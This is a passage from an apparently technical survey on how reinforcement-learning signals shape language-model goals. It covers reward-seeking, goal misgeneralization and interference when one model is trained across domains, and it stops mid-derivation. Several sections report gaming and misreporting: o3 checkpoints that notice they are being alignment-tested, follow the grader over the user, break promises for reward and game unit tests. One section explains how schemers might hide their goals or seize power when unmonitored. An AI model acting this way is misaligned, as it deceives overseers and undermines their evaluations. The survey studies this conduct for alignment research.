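In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya examined part of the reinforcement learning that produced the reasoning model o3, before any safety training. During this stage, the model did more "metagaming", their term for reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the scenario in the prompt. Metagaming increased on alignment tests, on capability tests and in games. On the alignment tests, the share of answers in which the model remarked that its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this stage included no alignment tasks. The increase across different settings fits the idea that training favors a strategy the tasks share.

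In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards, since a model can reason about a grader without obeying it. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader preferred a certain coding style and users preferred the opposite. In the other, the preferences were reversed. If each copy adopts the style that its documents attribute to the grader, the model is following the grader over the user.

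The model's tendency to side with the grader, averaged over 14 coding tests, increased across four checkpoints of the o3 run, while its choices between other authorities, such as users and company leaders, changed much less. Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty with a task the model could complete only by breaking a promise. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when its documents described a grader that rewards completing tasks, and 9% when they described one that rewards honesty. An early checkpoint broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

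These results show that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking, but they don't show that diversity is the cause. The late checkpoint had received more training than the early one, and the experiment did not vary the number of environments separately. Højmark and colleagues also measured two models that Redwood Research had trained only on coding tasks to exploit unit tests. On one coding-style choice, the average shift toward the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other. Narrow training can therefore increase reward-seeking too, at least within coding. To isolate the effect of diversity, *Physics of RL* proposes training models on different subsets of environments and checking whether reward-seeking prevails from a lower starting probability when there are more environments.

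It is also unclear whether these models seek reward as an end or as a means to another goal. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a test in which a hint about reward contradicts the user's instruction. The late o3 checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early one, including when the hint mentioned a "score" or "grade", but not when it mentioned a "cost" or "loss". One commenter took such open cheating as a sign that the model wanted reward for its own sake, since a model protecting a hidden goal would avoid exposing itself. The reply was that developers rarely retrain a model enough after such cheating to remove a hidden goal, so a model with one might cheat as well. The method of Højmark and colleagues cannot distinguish a model that wants reward for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect another goal. In the second case, reward-seeking is one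 more shared means, and the model's ends could still differ between contexts.

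## The view that training signals shape behavior without becoming goals

Alex Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward is a means of changing a network. On this view, what the changed network aims at, if anything, is a separate question, so a training signal need not become a goal of the model, even if models can learn to seek reward.

### Reward as reinforcement

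The argument covers policy-gradient algorithms, a family that includes PPO. The simplest of them samples an action and updates the parameters by

θ ← θ + ηR ∇log π(action | situation),

where π is the probability that the network gave to the action and R is the reward. R is only a multiplier. It sets how strongly the update reinforces the action, while the gradient sets which computations in the network change. Nothing in the rule requires the network to represent R or to value it.

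In one of Turner's examples, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. The computations active at that moment are mostly about trash, such as recognizing and grasping it, so the update strengthens those. The robot may later learn that the button causes the updates. That knowledge alone gives it no reason to seize the button, because training has never reinforced choosing actions in order to get the button pressed.

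Turner answers the objection that training selects for high reward by arguing that it selects just as strongly for everything that accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a certain place, and that place contains the only red object, training also selects for reaching red objects. Evolution likewise selected people for leaving descendants, but few people make that their main aim. Some theorems guarantee that an algorithm will find the highest-reward policy, but they assume much more thorough exploration than a real agent could carry out.

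Turner also argues against reading a reward function as a utility function, which expresses how good outcomes are. If that is right, a weighted sum of rewards describes how strongly training reinforces each kind of behavior, not how the trained model will value the results.

### Why selection may still favor reward-seeking

Paul Christiano gave the best-known reply in a comment on the essay. He argues that a system that understands the world well should get more reward by choosing actions because they will lead to reward than by trying to complete the task, so gradient descent should come to favor the first policy. The two policies get equal reward only if reward matches task completion perfectly, which Christiano considers an extremely strong condition. Lukas Finnveden adds that a model trained on human ratings can almost always score slightly higher by working out what the rater will like.

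Steven Byrnes answers that a model may acquire the goal of completing tasks early in training, while reward and completion still coincide, and later avoid exploring the cases where they differ. Regularization could also favor a policy that receives slightly less reward. The outcome therefore depends largely on how often reward differs from task completion.

*When is reward ever the optimization target* offers another reply, that a simple learning rule can produce a sophisticated learner. Evolution has no model of the world and makes no plans, but it produced humans, who have models and make plans. A policy-gradient algorithm could similarly produce a network with an internal planner that pursues reward. So the update rule does not prevent reward-seeking, but the example of evolution also supports Turner, since human planning is mostly not aimed at leaving descendants.

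In *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner withdrew part of his original argument, which had assumed that a model would learn about reward only after forming other values. Language models learn about reward during pretraining, so reinforcement learning can strengthen reasoning about it from the start. Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that it will not arise spontaneously from reinforcement learning.

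The same post distinguishes pursuing the reward signal itself from finding unintended solutions to a task, such as hardcoding the answers to unit tests. When the AI company Anthropic gave a model opportunities to rewrite its own reward function, the model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) report a case in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* that looks more like pursuing reward than solving the task. A late o3 checkpoint, asked for a random odd number, returned 4 because a stray block of metadata described a grader that rewarded even numbers. Turner had defined a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. The checkpoint made that choice here, but one selected transcript cannot show that it would do so reliably. This case and the checkpoints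 whose honesty depended on their beliefs about the grader are evidence against the strongest version of the view, that models never aim at reward.

### The behavioral selection model

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) offers a framework that covers both sides of this dispute. It starts from cognitive patterns, which are computations in a network that affect its actions, sometimes only in certain contexts. A pattern's influence is how much it changes the probabilities of those actions. To predict which patterns will have influence after training, we work out how each one would make the model act during training, then trace how much the consequences of those actions strengthen the pattern.

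For example, suppose a coding model's reward is the number of tests its program passes plus a score from a reward model. A pattern that leads to passing more tests raises the reward, which reinforces the pattern and gives it more influence when people use the model. The last step is to weight this fitness by the pattern's prior likelihood, meaning how likely the network is to learn it for reasons other than reward. A simple pattern that pretraining has made common can therefore have more influence than a fitter one that rarely arises.

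Mallen and Shlegeris compare this weighing to Bayesian updating. Under Bayes' rule, two hypotheses that predict the evidence equally well keep the same relative probability. Reinforcement learning can instead widen a gap between two equally rewarded patterns, as Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, proved for a simplified model. It consists of several fixed policies with weights wᵢ that add up to one, where policy i earns an average reward rᵢ. The overall average is J = w₁r₁ + … + w_Nr_N. Each weight is proportional to exp(ηᵢ), and gradient ascent changes ηᵢ at the rate wᵢ(rᵢ − J). If policies i and j both earn the highest reward r*, then

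d/dt log(wᵢ/wⱼ) = (wᵢ − wⱼ)(r* − J).

This is positive whenever policy i has the larger weight and some weight remains on worse policies. Suppose policies A and B always earn a reward of 1 and policy C earns 0, with starting weights of 30%, 20% and 50%. By the time its lower reward has reduced C to 1%, A has risen to 82% and B has fallen to 17%, because A started with more weight than B.

Barzdukas and colleagues then trained a language model with 1 billion parameters to behave like a mixture of two policies, named Alice and Bob. Alice answered multiple-choice questions labeled A and refused otherwise identical questions labeled B, while Bob did the opposite. Reinforcement learning on questions labeled A raised accuracy on them from 40% to 63% but lowered accuracy on those labeled B from 40% to zero, because the model almost always acted as Alice. The experiment shows that training can select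 between existing policies, but not how often it does so in ordinary models, because the researchers built these two policies into the model.

### Three kinds of motivation that earn the same reward

In the behavioral selection model, a motivation is a pattern that favors actions the AI expects to lead to some result. The term is broad enough to include a tendency to close every open bracket in a program, so a motivation may be much narrower than a goal that operates across situations. Mallen and Shlegeris describe three kinds of motivation that could earn the highest reward in training.

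Fitness-seekers aim to be selected, or aim for something that directly causes selection, such as reward. Redwood Research distinguishes among models that seek reward over a whole training episode, models that seek reinforcement for the current action, and models that seek influence in deployment even if they get less reward. Schemers want something that being selected would help them achieve. For example, a model that wants as many paperclips as possible in the long run needs influence after training, so it earns reward to get that influence. A kludge combines narrower motivations, such as passing tests when writing code and pleasing raters in conversation, that together produce highly rewarded behavior. It can include habits and fixed rules that do not aim at any outcome.

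Suppose a coding problem comes with a faulty test that rejects correct programs. All three kinds of model would write a program that passes the test, but for different reasons. They would receive equal reward, so reinforcement would not favor any one of their motivations over the others. A model motivated only to write correct code would receive less reward.

| Situation | Reward-seeker | Schemer | Kludge |
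|---|---|---|---|
| A faulty test in training | Passes it | Passes it | Passes it |
| A credible offer of reward for harmful behavior | Accepts | Probably declines, to avoid retraining | Depends on which motivations the offer activates |
| An unmonitored chance to gain lasting power | Depends on whether it would affect reward | Probably takes it | Depends on the motivations |

If reward does not separate the three, their prior likelihoods matter more. A single goal that works everywhere is simple, which favors fitness-seekers and schemers. There are many more possible long-term goals than close causes of selection, which seems to favor schemers. One commenter objects that counting goals proves nothing unless we know how likely a network is to learn each one. A schemer must also reason that reward is worth seeking only while it serves the long-term goal. Redwood Research suggests that this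 reasoning might fade because it never changes what the model does in training.

Kludges are faster because a habit requires less computation than a plan. But they don't provide a response to new kinds of tasks, so training on such tasks may strengthen more general motivations instead. For mixed training, the number of different reward functions may therefore matter more than the number of tasks. Mallen and Shlegeris point out that if developers use only a few reward functions, one motivation for each could be enough to earn the highest reward.

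The three kinds are also only approximately equal. Real training does not reach the highest possible reward, and if early penalties deter a model from one kind of cheating, it may never discover a subtler version that would earn reward. Developers also test models before release, and rejecting those that visibly seek reward could select for the intended motivations or for schemers that hide well. Oliver Habryka, commenting on the post, argues that it omits reflection, through which a capable model might revise its own motivations.

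### Why a point on the Pareto front does not fix a goal

The same ambiguity appears in ordinary optimization. Suppose two features, A and B, are equal in every training task. For example, A might be 1 when a program is correct, and B might be 1 when it passes the tests. If a predictor scores each program as aA + bB, its score in training is (a + b)A, so every training loss depends only on a + b. All predictors with a + b = 1 therefore have the same training losses, whatever the tasks and their weights.

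A program that is correct but fails a faulty test has A = 1 and B = 0, so its score is a. The predictor with a = 1 and b = 0 gives it a score of 1, and the one with a = 0 and b = 1 gives it 0.

The ambiguity remains even when there is a trade-off between signals. If L₁ = (a + b)² and L₂ = (a + b − 1)², the Pareto front is the curve from the report's first example, with a + b in place of θ. Equal weights give a + b = 1/2, but a can still take any value. Each point on the front corresponds to a line of parameter settings that give different results on the new program.

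Training still ends at one of these settings, but the losses do not determine which. Gradient descent on (a + b − 1)² changes a and b by equal amounts, so starting from a₀ and b₀, it ends at a = (1 + a₀ − b₀)/2, which is 1/2 if both start at zero. If the network represents B twice as strongly, so that the score is aA + 2bB, gradient descent from zero ends at a = 1/5 and b = 2/5. B then contributes 80% of the score on the training tasks.

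*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) generalizes the point to agents. It defines training as ambiguous between two objectives if both have the same optimal policies in every training situation. If the objectives differ substantially in new situations, an agent trained this way may optimize the wrong one there.

### Goal misgeneralization in experiments

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) uses simple video games to show that an agent can keep its abilities in a new situation but use them to pursue something other than the intended goal. In CoinRun, the researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a similar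 agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent collected it in 55.50%, so most of those successes were probably accidental.

In another test, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The training reward had never distinguished color from shape, so neither choice was an error by that standard. The CoinRun agent had two components, one that chose actions and one that predicted future reward, and they learned different substitutes for the coin. A signal can therefore produce more than one version of its target within the same network.

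More varied training can reduce the problem. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels reduced it greatly. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al., 2022) found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could also find them elsewhere.

The number of such levels needed depends on the task. In the example with features A and B, if a fraction p of the training cases have A = 1, B = 0 and a target of 1, while all the others have A = B = 1, the average loss is (1 − p)(a + b − 1)² + p(a − 1)². This is lowest only at a = 1 and b = 0. But the predictor that uses B alone has a loss of p, so it is almost optimal when p is small. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, proved a similar result for reinforcement learning. If the share of levels that distinguish the intended goal from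 a substitute is no larger than the allowed shortfall from the best average reward, some policy within that shortfall fully pursues the substitute. In their three maze games, such levels had to make up about 1% to 10% of the training levels for standard training to avoid the problem.

They propose training on the levels where the agent's reward falls furthest below the best achievable. In theory, this prevents goal misgeneralization on any mixture of the available levels. In practice, it needed a smaller share of distinguishing levels than standard training did, but most versions failed when those levels were extremely rare. The method also needs a reliable reward in those levels. Højmark and colleagues warn that adding training cases may not remove reward-seeking at all, because a model that correctly predicts the grader earns full reward in every case.

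In a later study, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach one colored shape, or one and then another in a second stage, and tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second. Agents came to value a feature more when both targets shared it, while the second target's new feature gained less value than it otherwise would have. Shape generally mattered more than color, the reverse of the yellow gem result, so which feature a network favors seems to depend on the details of the setup.

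Brown and Young explain these patterns with a model in which each training stage moves a few hidden values to a nearby point that satisfies the current target. A simplified version has three features, A, B and C, whose values a, b and c start at zero. The first target has features A and B and requires a + b = 1, while the second has B and C and requires b + c = 1. The first stage gives (1/2, 1/2, 0), and the second changes this to (1/2, 3/4, 1/4). Reversing the stages gives (1/4, 3/4, 1/2). Given a choice between an object with only A and one with only C, an agent trained in the original order would prefer A, while one trained in the reverse order would prefer C.

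The agents' preferences were also fairly coherent. In 89.73% of held-out pairs, a single score for each object correctly predicted which of the two an agent would choose more often. Nothing in training required this consistency, so training signals can produce something like a ranking, even if it is not the one the developer intended. However, the agents were small networks in mazes, and their choices involved only colors and shapes.

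### Where losses and goals come apart

Many parameter settings have the same losses, so we cannot infer from a model's position on the Pareto front what it values when features that occurred together in training separate. This weakens the view that a mixture of signals is one weighted objective, at least as an account of goals, because the weights may determine the losses exactly and still leave *a* undetermined. It also limits the view that training favors what tasks share, because the training tasks share A and B equally.

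The effect of training order is a problem for the view that a large network need not compromise. In the three-feature example, a = 1/3, b = 2/3 and c = 1/3 would satisfy both targets perfectly, but neither order of training reaches this setting. Training in stages may miss a perfect solution even when the network has the capacity for it. The example also weakens the view that conflicting gradients explain instability, because order changes the agent's preferences even though the two targets are compatible.

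Some trade-offs never arise in training. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, rewarding it for opening chests, each of which required a key. Every key was therefore useful. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent often collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests. It had never encountered surplus keys in training, so it could not have learned from the reward that they were worthless. Untested trade-offs undermine the weighted-objective view's prediction of a constant exchange rate between objectives. They equally undermine the large-network view's suggestion that each context will keep its own goal, because neither training signal may ever have scored a prompt that combines contexts.

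Rewards are also proxies for what developers want. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) restates a standard definition under which a proxy is hackable if it ever scores one policy higher than another that is better by the true reward. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this problem goal misspecification and separates it from goal misgeneralization. It also describes an experiment in which feedback made models better at convincing human evaluators but no better at answering correctly.

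This makes the large-network view less reassuring, because a network that reaches the best possible score on every signal may also exploit each signal's flaws. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) argues that more capable models can exploit subtler flaws, and proposes testing models on proxies they were not trained on. Such a test could expose a model that had learned only the flaws of its training rewards, but a model could still pass if it worked out what earns a high score on the new test.

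## Do signals from different domains interfere in language models?

Developers often use reinforcement learning to train one model in several domains, such as mathematics, coding and chat. Each domain has its own prompts and its own grader, so one domain can harm another only through the shared parameters. This setting tests three of the views. If conflicting gradients cause the damage, joint training should do the most harm to domains with opposing gradients. If capacity is the limit, a large enough network should match a separate specialist model in every domain. If training favors what tasks share, training on some domains should improve performance on others.

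### Four ways to combine domains

Joint training mixes prompts from all the domains, while sequential training finishes one domain before it starts the next.

The other two recipes begin with a specialist for each domain, all trained from the same starting parameters θ₀. The difference τᵢ = θᵢ − θ₀ between a specialist's parameters and the starting ones is its task vector. Weight merging adds the task vectors to the starting model without further training:

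θ = θ₀ + λ(τ₁ + … + τ_N).

If the task vectors are at right angles to one another, the merged model moves λ times as far in each specialist's direction as that specialist did, where λ is a scaling factor the developer chooses. More elaborate merging rules first discard small changes or changes with conflicting signs.

Multi-teacher on-policy distillation, which Upstage used for Solar Open 2, trains a student on its own answers, with the specialist for each prompt's domain as its teacher. In the experiments below, the student also starts from θ₀. The loss is the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, added up over the answer's tokens:

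L(θ) = E[ Σₜ Σᵥ π_θ(v | sₜ) log( π_θ(v | sₜ) / π_d(v | sₜ) ) ].

Here sₜ is the prompt plus the answer so far, v runs over the vocabulary, and π_θ and π_d are the probabilities from the student and from the teacher for domain d. Ma, Wei and colleagues show in *MOPD* (2026) that the gradient has the same form as in reinforcement learning, except that every token yₜ gets its own score, log π_d(yₜ) − log π_θ(yₜ). If the student gives a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.4, the score is 0.69 and the update makes the token more likely. If the teacher instead gives it 0.05, the score is −1.39 and the update makes the token less likely.

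The student learns from its own answers because a teacher's answers don't show how to continue after a mistake the teacher would not make. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) cites a classic result that, in the worst case, the total error caused by small imitation mistakes grows with the square of the sequence length.

Distillation from several teachers still minimizes a weighted sum of losses, but each loss has a known minimum of zero, which its teacher reaches. If the teachers are the same size as the student, how closely the student matches all of them indicates whether one network has the capacity for all their skills.

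### Similar averages, different strengths

Wang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *To Mix or To Merge*, trained a model with 4 billion parameters on 14 million demonstrations, then used reinforcement learning in five domains: mathematics, coding, science, instruction following and tool use. They trained five specialists, one per domain, for 400 steps each, and a joint model for 1,000 steps on the pooled data. The joint model beat the relevant specialist on six of nine benchmarks, scored about two points lower on both coding tests and scored about the same on a science test. It averaged 61.2, compared with 61.6 for a model distilled from the specialists.

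The joint run used 58.3% of the GPU hours needed for the five specialists and the distillation combined. When both approaches used 1,000 training steps in total, with 200 for each specialist, joint training scored 4.15 points higher on average. Some domains also helped others. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the mathematics specialist scored 58.5 and the science specialist only 53.8. However, Wang and colleagues report that joint training severely damaged the model's ability to verify the steps of a solution, a loss that the benchmark averages do not show.

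*Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared three recipes on the same five domains, starting from instruction-tuned models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. In the table, AIME is a mathematics competition and IFBench tests instruction following. The specialists' scores come from five separate models, each tested on its own domain.

| Recipe | Average, 4B | Average, 8B | AIME 2025, 8B | IFBench, 4B | Total cost, 4B |
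|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 57.0 | 42.0 | 19.0 | 30.3 | – |
| Five specialists | 63.9 | 53.8 | 39.2 | 49.0 | 1.00 |
| Merging | 63.7 | 53.7 | 41.4 | 41.0 | 1.00 |
| Joint training | 62.3 | 54.6 | 45.7 | 39.8 | 0.58 |
| Distillation | 63.3 | 53.2 | 37.1 | 47.3 | 1.14 |

The recipes' averages differ by at most 1.4 points at either model size, but joint training beat distillation by 8.6 points on AIME 2025. The science and coding data improved mathematics performance. The larger joint model outperformed the mathematics specialist despite seeing fewer mathematics prompts (25,800 versus 38,400). The other domains' data did not improve instruction following, which depended mainly on how many instruction-following prompts the model had seen. Since these made up only 19% of the joint data, the low IFBench score probably reflects too few of these prompts more than interference from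 other domains.

Merging also did worse on IFBench. With λ = 0.6, the merged models kept 57% of the specialist's gain at the smaller size and 66% at the larger. We would expect roughly this result if the gain is proportional to how far the weights move and no other domain contributes. Distillation kept more of the gain but did not beat its teachers on average, because its loss measures only how closely the student matches them.

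Wu and colleagues also measured the angles between task vectors in a middle layer. Mathematics and science had a cosine of 0.022 in the smaller model and 0.051 in the larger, while no pair involving instruction following or tool use exceeded 0.0023 in absolute value. These are small, but two random vectors with 100 million entries, about the size of one layer, typically have a cosine of around 0.0001. Domains with more similar task vectors generally helped each other more. However, the smaller instruction-following specialist lost 9.8 points on tool use even though those two task vectors were almost at right angles.

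Ma and colleagues found a clearer advantage for distillation. They trained a model with 30 billion parameters on mathematics, instruction following and software repair, and scored each recipe by the share of the specialists' gains that it achieved:

(score − starting score) / (specialist's score − starting score).

Distillation achieved an average of 0.937 over the three domains, joint training 0.882 and sequential training 0.775. Merging achieved 0.857 when the researchers added task vectors, but only 0.328 when they averaged the specialists' parameters.

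This measure magnifies small differences where the specialists gained little. In ordinary accuracy, distillation led joint training by 0.2 points in mathematics, 1.1 in instruction following and 1.6 in software repair. The software repair gap is eight of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, and each model attempted each problem only once. The study's results are therefore closer to the other two than its headline scores suggest. The study has stronger evidence that distillation is faster. The student approached its teacher on instruction following after about 25,000 samples from that domain, while joint training needed 150,000 to 180,000.

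### Stronger interference and the effect of order

*Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* reports more harm from combining domains. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics, with a program checking the answers, and on general chat, with a reward model scoring the responses. Training on mathematics first left the model 9.6 points worse at chat than a model trained on chat alone. Training on chat first left it only 1.3 points behind a mathematics specialist on mathematics, but its chat score dropped sharply during the second stage. Models trained on both domains together also scored below the specialists, even on mathematics when nine-tenths of the prompts were mathematical.

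The researchers attribute part of this to entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probabilities. Mathematics training usually lowered entropy and chat training raised it. A model with low entropy produces less varied answers, so later reinforcement learning has fewer alternatives to choose from.

In *One Step, One Lead*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model jointly on equal amounts of mathematics, coding, instruction following and chat. Its mathematics score rose from 53.1 to 56.3 and its chat score from 63.9 to 69.0, but its coding score fell from 33.1 to 26.0. Too little coding training can't explain a score below the starting point. However, the same recipe raised an 8-billion-parameter model's coding score from 17.5 to 21.2.

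Modular gradient surgery removes conflicting parts of the gradients within each module. In this comparison, it raised the larger model's average over the four domains from 43.0 to 45.6 but lowered the smaller model's from 35.1 to 32.7.

The order of training can matter more than the choice between joint and sequential training. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 problems from each domain. Training on mathematics and then science gave scores of 83.3% in mathematics and 40.8% in science, while the reverse order gave 77.8% and 25.4%. When they added logic puzzles, the best order averaged 70.0%, the worst 56.3% and joint training 71.9%.

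Some of this sensitivity may come from the format of the answers. The science test has four options per question, so guessing would score 25%. The untrained model scored only about 10%, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer. The science stage probably taught the model how to format its answers as well as how to reason about science, and later mathematics training may have undone some of the formatting it had learned.

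### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Starting model | Domains | Joint training compared with specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 4B, after demonstrations | Mathematics, coding, science, instructions, tools | Better on six of nine tests |
| Wu and colleagues | 4B and 8B, instruction-tuned | The same five | 1.6 points lower and 0.8 higher on average |
| Ma and colleagues | 30B, after demonstrations | Mathematics, instructions, software repair | 88% of their gains |
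| *Modular Gradient Surgery* | 7B | Mathematics, chat | Lower on both |
| Yang and colleagues | 4B, pretrained only | Mathematics, science, logic | 2.2 points higher on average |

The choice of domains explains much of the disagreement. Mathematics, science and coding all reward long, careful reasoning and mostly help each other. The clearest harm from joint training appears in the two studies that include chat scored by a reward model, where mathematics and chat push the model's entropy in opposite directions. Two studies are too few to establish a rule, and tool use and instruction following also conflicted in one model.

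Interference also depends on the starting model. A model trained on demonstrations learns what a usable answer looks like before reinforcement learning begins. Without demonstrations, it also has to learn the answer format during each stage, and the next stage can disrupt what it learned.

When a joint run has a fixed number of steps, the domains share them, so a joint model may score below a specialist only because it trained less on that domain. The chat experiments are stronger evidence of interference because each domain got the same two passes over its data in the balanced joint run as in specialist training. Opposite changes in two domains can cancel out in an average, and normalized scores can make a one-point difference look large. Most of these results come from single training runs, and AIME has only 30 problems a year, so small differences between recipes may not be repeatable.

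### How a small change can damage another skill

In *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026) looked for the cause of interference inside a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model. They trained it on coding, mathematics, question answering and creative writing, in that order, and then briefly on mathematics again.

| Test | Start | After coding | After mathematics | After questions | After writing | After refresher |
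|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 43.19 | 59.63 | 66.49 | 59.90 | 57.66 | 66.04 |
| Coding | 29.57 | 52.67 | 50.69 | 50.99 | 50.47 | 51.05 |
| Questions | 60.64 | 60.89 | 60.52 | 62.34 | 62.34 | 62.49 |
| Writing | 82.44 | 82.40 | 81.44 | 81.79 | 86.52 | 85.96 |

Training on coding raised the mathematics score by 16 points, but the two later stages lowered it by almost 9. Three-quarters of that loss came during the question-answering stage. Scores on coding and question answering changed little in later stages.

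Gradient conflict across the whole model does not explain the loss. The cosine similarity between the mathematics and question-answering gradients stayed close to zero, although the gradients consistently conflicted in some modules and aligned in others. Ding and colleagues measured these gradients during a separate joint run, so the measurements are only indirect evidence about the sequential run.

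Training on different domains also tended to change different neurons. The researchers trained a specialist in each domain and listed the 10% of neurons in each layer that changed most. On average, two specialists' lists shared less than a third of their neurons, compared with a tenth for random lists. The researchers then listed the neurons most active when the model worked on each domain. Mathematics and question answering shared about two-thirds of these neurons, while creative writing shared less than half with any other domain. Training on question answering can therefore alter neurons that mathematics training changed little but that the model still uses for mathematics.

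To describe the resulting damage, let θ_A be the parameters after mathematics training and δ the change that later training makes. The mathematics loss then rises by

L_A(θ_A + δ) − L_A(θ_A) = g_A · δ + ½ δᵀH̄_Aδ,

where g_A is the gradient of the mathematics loss at θ_A, and H̄_A is a weighted average of its second derivatives along the straight line from θ_A to θ_A + δ. The first-order term, g_A · δ, is small if mathematics training has nearly converged or if δ is almost at right angles to g_A. The curvature term depends on how sharply the mathematics loss bends in the direction of δ, and it can be large in either case.

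The cosine between two gradients compares only their directions at one point, so it gives no information about the curvature term. Suppose the mathematics loss is ½(x² + 100y²), and a third parameter, z, does not affect it. At x = 0.1 and y = 0, the gradient is (0.1, 0, 0), so changes to y and z are both at right angles to it. Raising z by 0.1 leaves the loss unchanged, but raising y by 0.1 increases it from 0.005 to 0.505.

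The same example shows why a short refresher can work. Gradient descent on the mathematics loss with a step size of 0.005 halves y at every step, so five steps remove 99.9% of the damage that came from changing y. These steps don't change z, so they preserve anything the other domain stored there. Ding and colleagues prove a similar result for gradient descent when the loss curves upward in the affected directions and those directions interact little with the rest. Their training used an adaptive optimizer and a changing reinforcement-learning objective, so the theorem explains the recovery only by analogy.

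An intervention supports the idea that a small part of the change causes much of the harm. The researchers selected neurons that were active in both domains, had changed substantially during question-answering training and had moved in conflicting directions. Reversing the changes to 1.3% of the neurons recovered 20.4% of the mathematics score lost in that stage, whereas doing the same for a random selection of equal size slightly reduced the score. Reversing the changes to a broader selection of 9.8%, which included attention units, recovered 57.4% of the loss and lowered the question-answering score by only 0.13 points.

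The evidence for the curvature term is less complete. At the end of mathematics training, the mathematics loss curved 4.5 to 7.4 times as sharply along the selected changes as along comparable random ones. Later in question-answering training, the curvature in that direction became negative. This is consistent with the formula, which gives the most weight to curvature near θ_A and none at the other end of the line. But Ding and colleagues did not measure the average along the line, so we don't know how much of the damage each term caused.

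Lin and colleagues provide separate evidence that gradient angles poorly predict interference. In small trials, they took one training step on mathematics and then one on chat. In some trials, the chat step substantially damaged mathematics performance even though the gradients were aligned. The extent to which the second step reversed the first step's changes to token probabilities was a better predictor, but its correlation with damage was only 0.40, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.69.

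### Specialist distillation in frontier models

Several developers describe training specialists and then distilling them into one model. *DeepSeek-V4* describes training separate experts for domains such as mathematics, coding, agent tasks and instruction following, then training a single student to learn from them through a reverse KL loss. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a student with seven specialist teachers. The developers switched off the graders during distillation, so no task reward entered the loss. *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists GLM-5, Kimi K3 and Nemotron-Cascade 2 among the models trained by distilling specialists.

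Xiaomi used the method for MiMo-V2-Flash, which has 309 billion parameters. According to Ma and colleagues, who include members of Xiaomi's model team, the student matched or beat the relevant teacher on five of seven benchmarks and fell short by 2.2 and 0.8 points on the other two. However, the teachers have to be similar to the student. When the researchers replaced the mathematics teacher of their 30-billion-parameter model with a much stronger model of different origin, the student's mathematics scores fell, dropping below 1% with one version of the loss.

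Distillation lets separate teams develop specialists in parallel, each with its own algorithm and settings, and a failed run affects only one domain. These advantages would matter even if the domains never harmed each other, so the popularity of distillation does not prove that joint training causes serious interference.

### Combined skills and untested goals

For capabilities, the experiments support the capacity and sharing views more than the view that conflict makes serious damage unavoidable. One network can retain most of what several specialists of its own size have learned, and the quick recovery of mathematics suggests that later training had disrupted the skill without erasing it. But the experiments may not have tested the limits of the networks' capacity. When Wu and colleagues allowed 32 attempts at each AIME problem, none of their combined 4-billion-parameter models solved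 detectably more problems than the starting model. Training had mainly made the models more likely to find solutions that the starting model could already find.

The benchmarks provide little evidence about goals because each one measures success in a single domain, where a model with a unified goal and a model with separate habits can get the same score. Distillation also complicates the question, because the student learns to match its teachers' probabilities whatever motivations produced them. If a coding teacher has learned to exploit faulty tests, its student may learn to do the same without being rewarded for it.

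Standard distillation also uses the prompt's domain label to pick one teacher for the whole answer. *MOPD-Router* points out that a single prompt may combine conversation, mathematics and code, in which case there is no predefined rule for choosing the teacher. Comparing how joint, sequential, merged and distilled models respond to such prompts would help test whether the recipes produce different goals.

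## What happens when several rewards score the same answer?

The domains in the previous section had separate prompts. When several rewards score the same answer instead, the outcome of training depends on whether any answer does well on all of them and on which answers the model already tends to give.

### The covariance law

Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, derived a rule for how one reward changes when training raises a combined score. For a given prompt, let p(y) be the probability that the model gives answer y, r(y) one of the rewards and s(y) the combined score. An idealized training step picks new probabilities q that maximize

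E_q[s] − (1/η) KL(q ‖ p),

where the KL divergence measures how far q has moved from p and η is the step size. The solution multiplies each answer's probability by exp(ηs(y)) and rescales the results to add up to one. For small η, this gives

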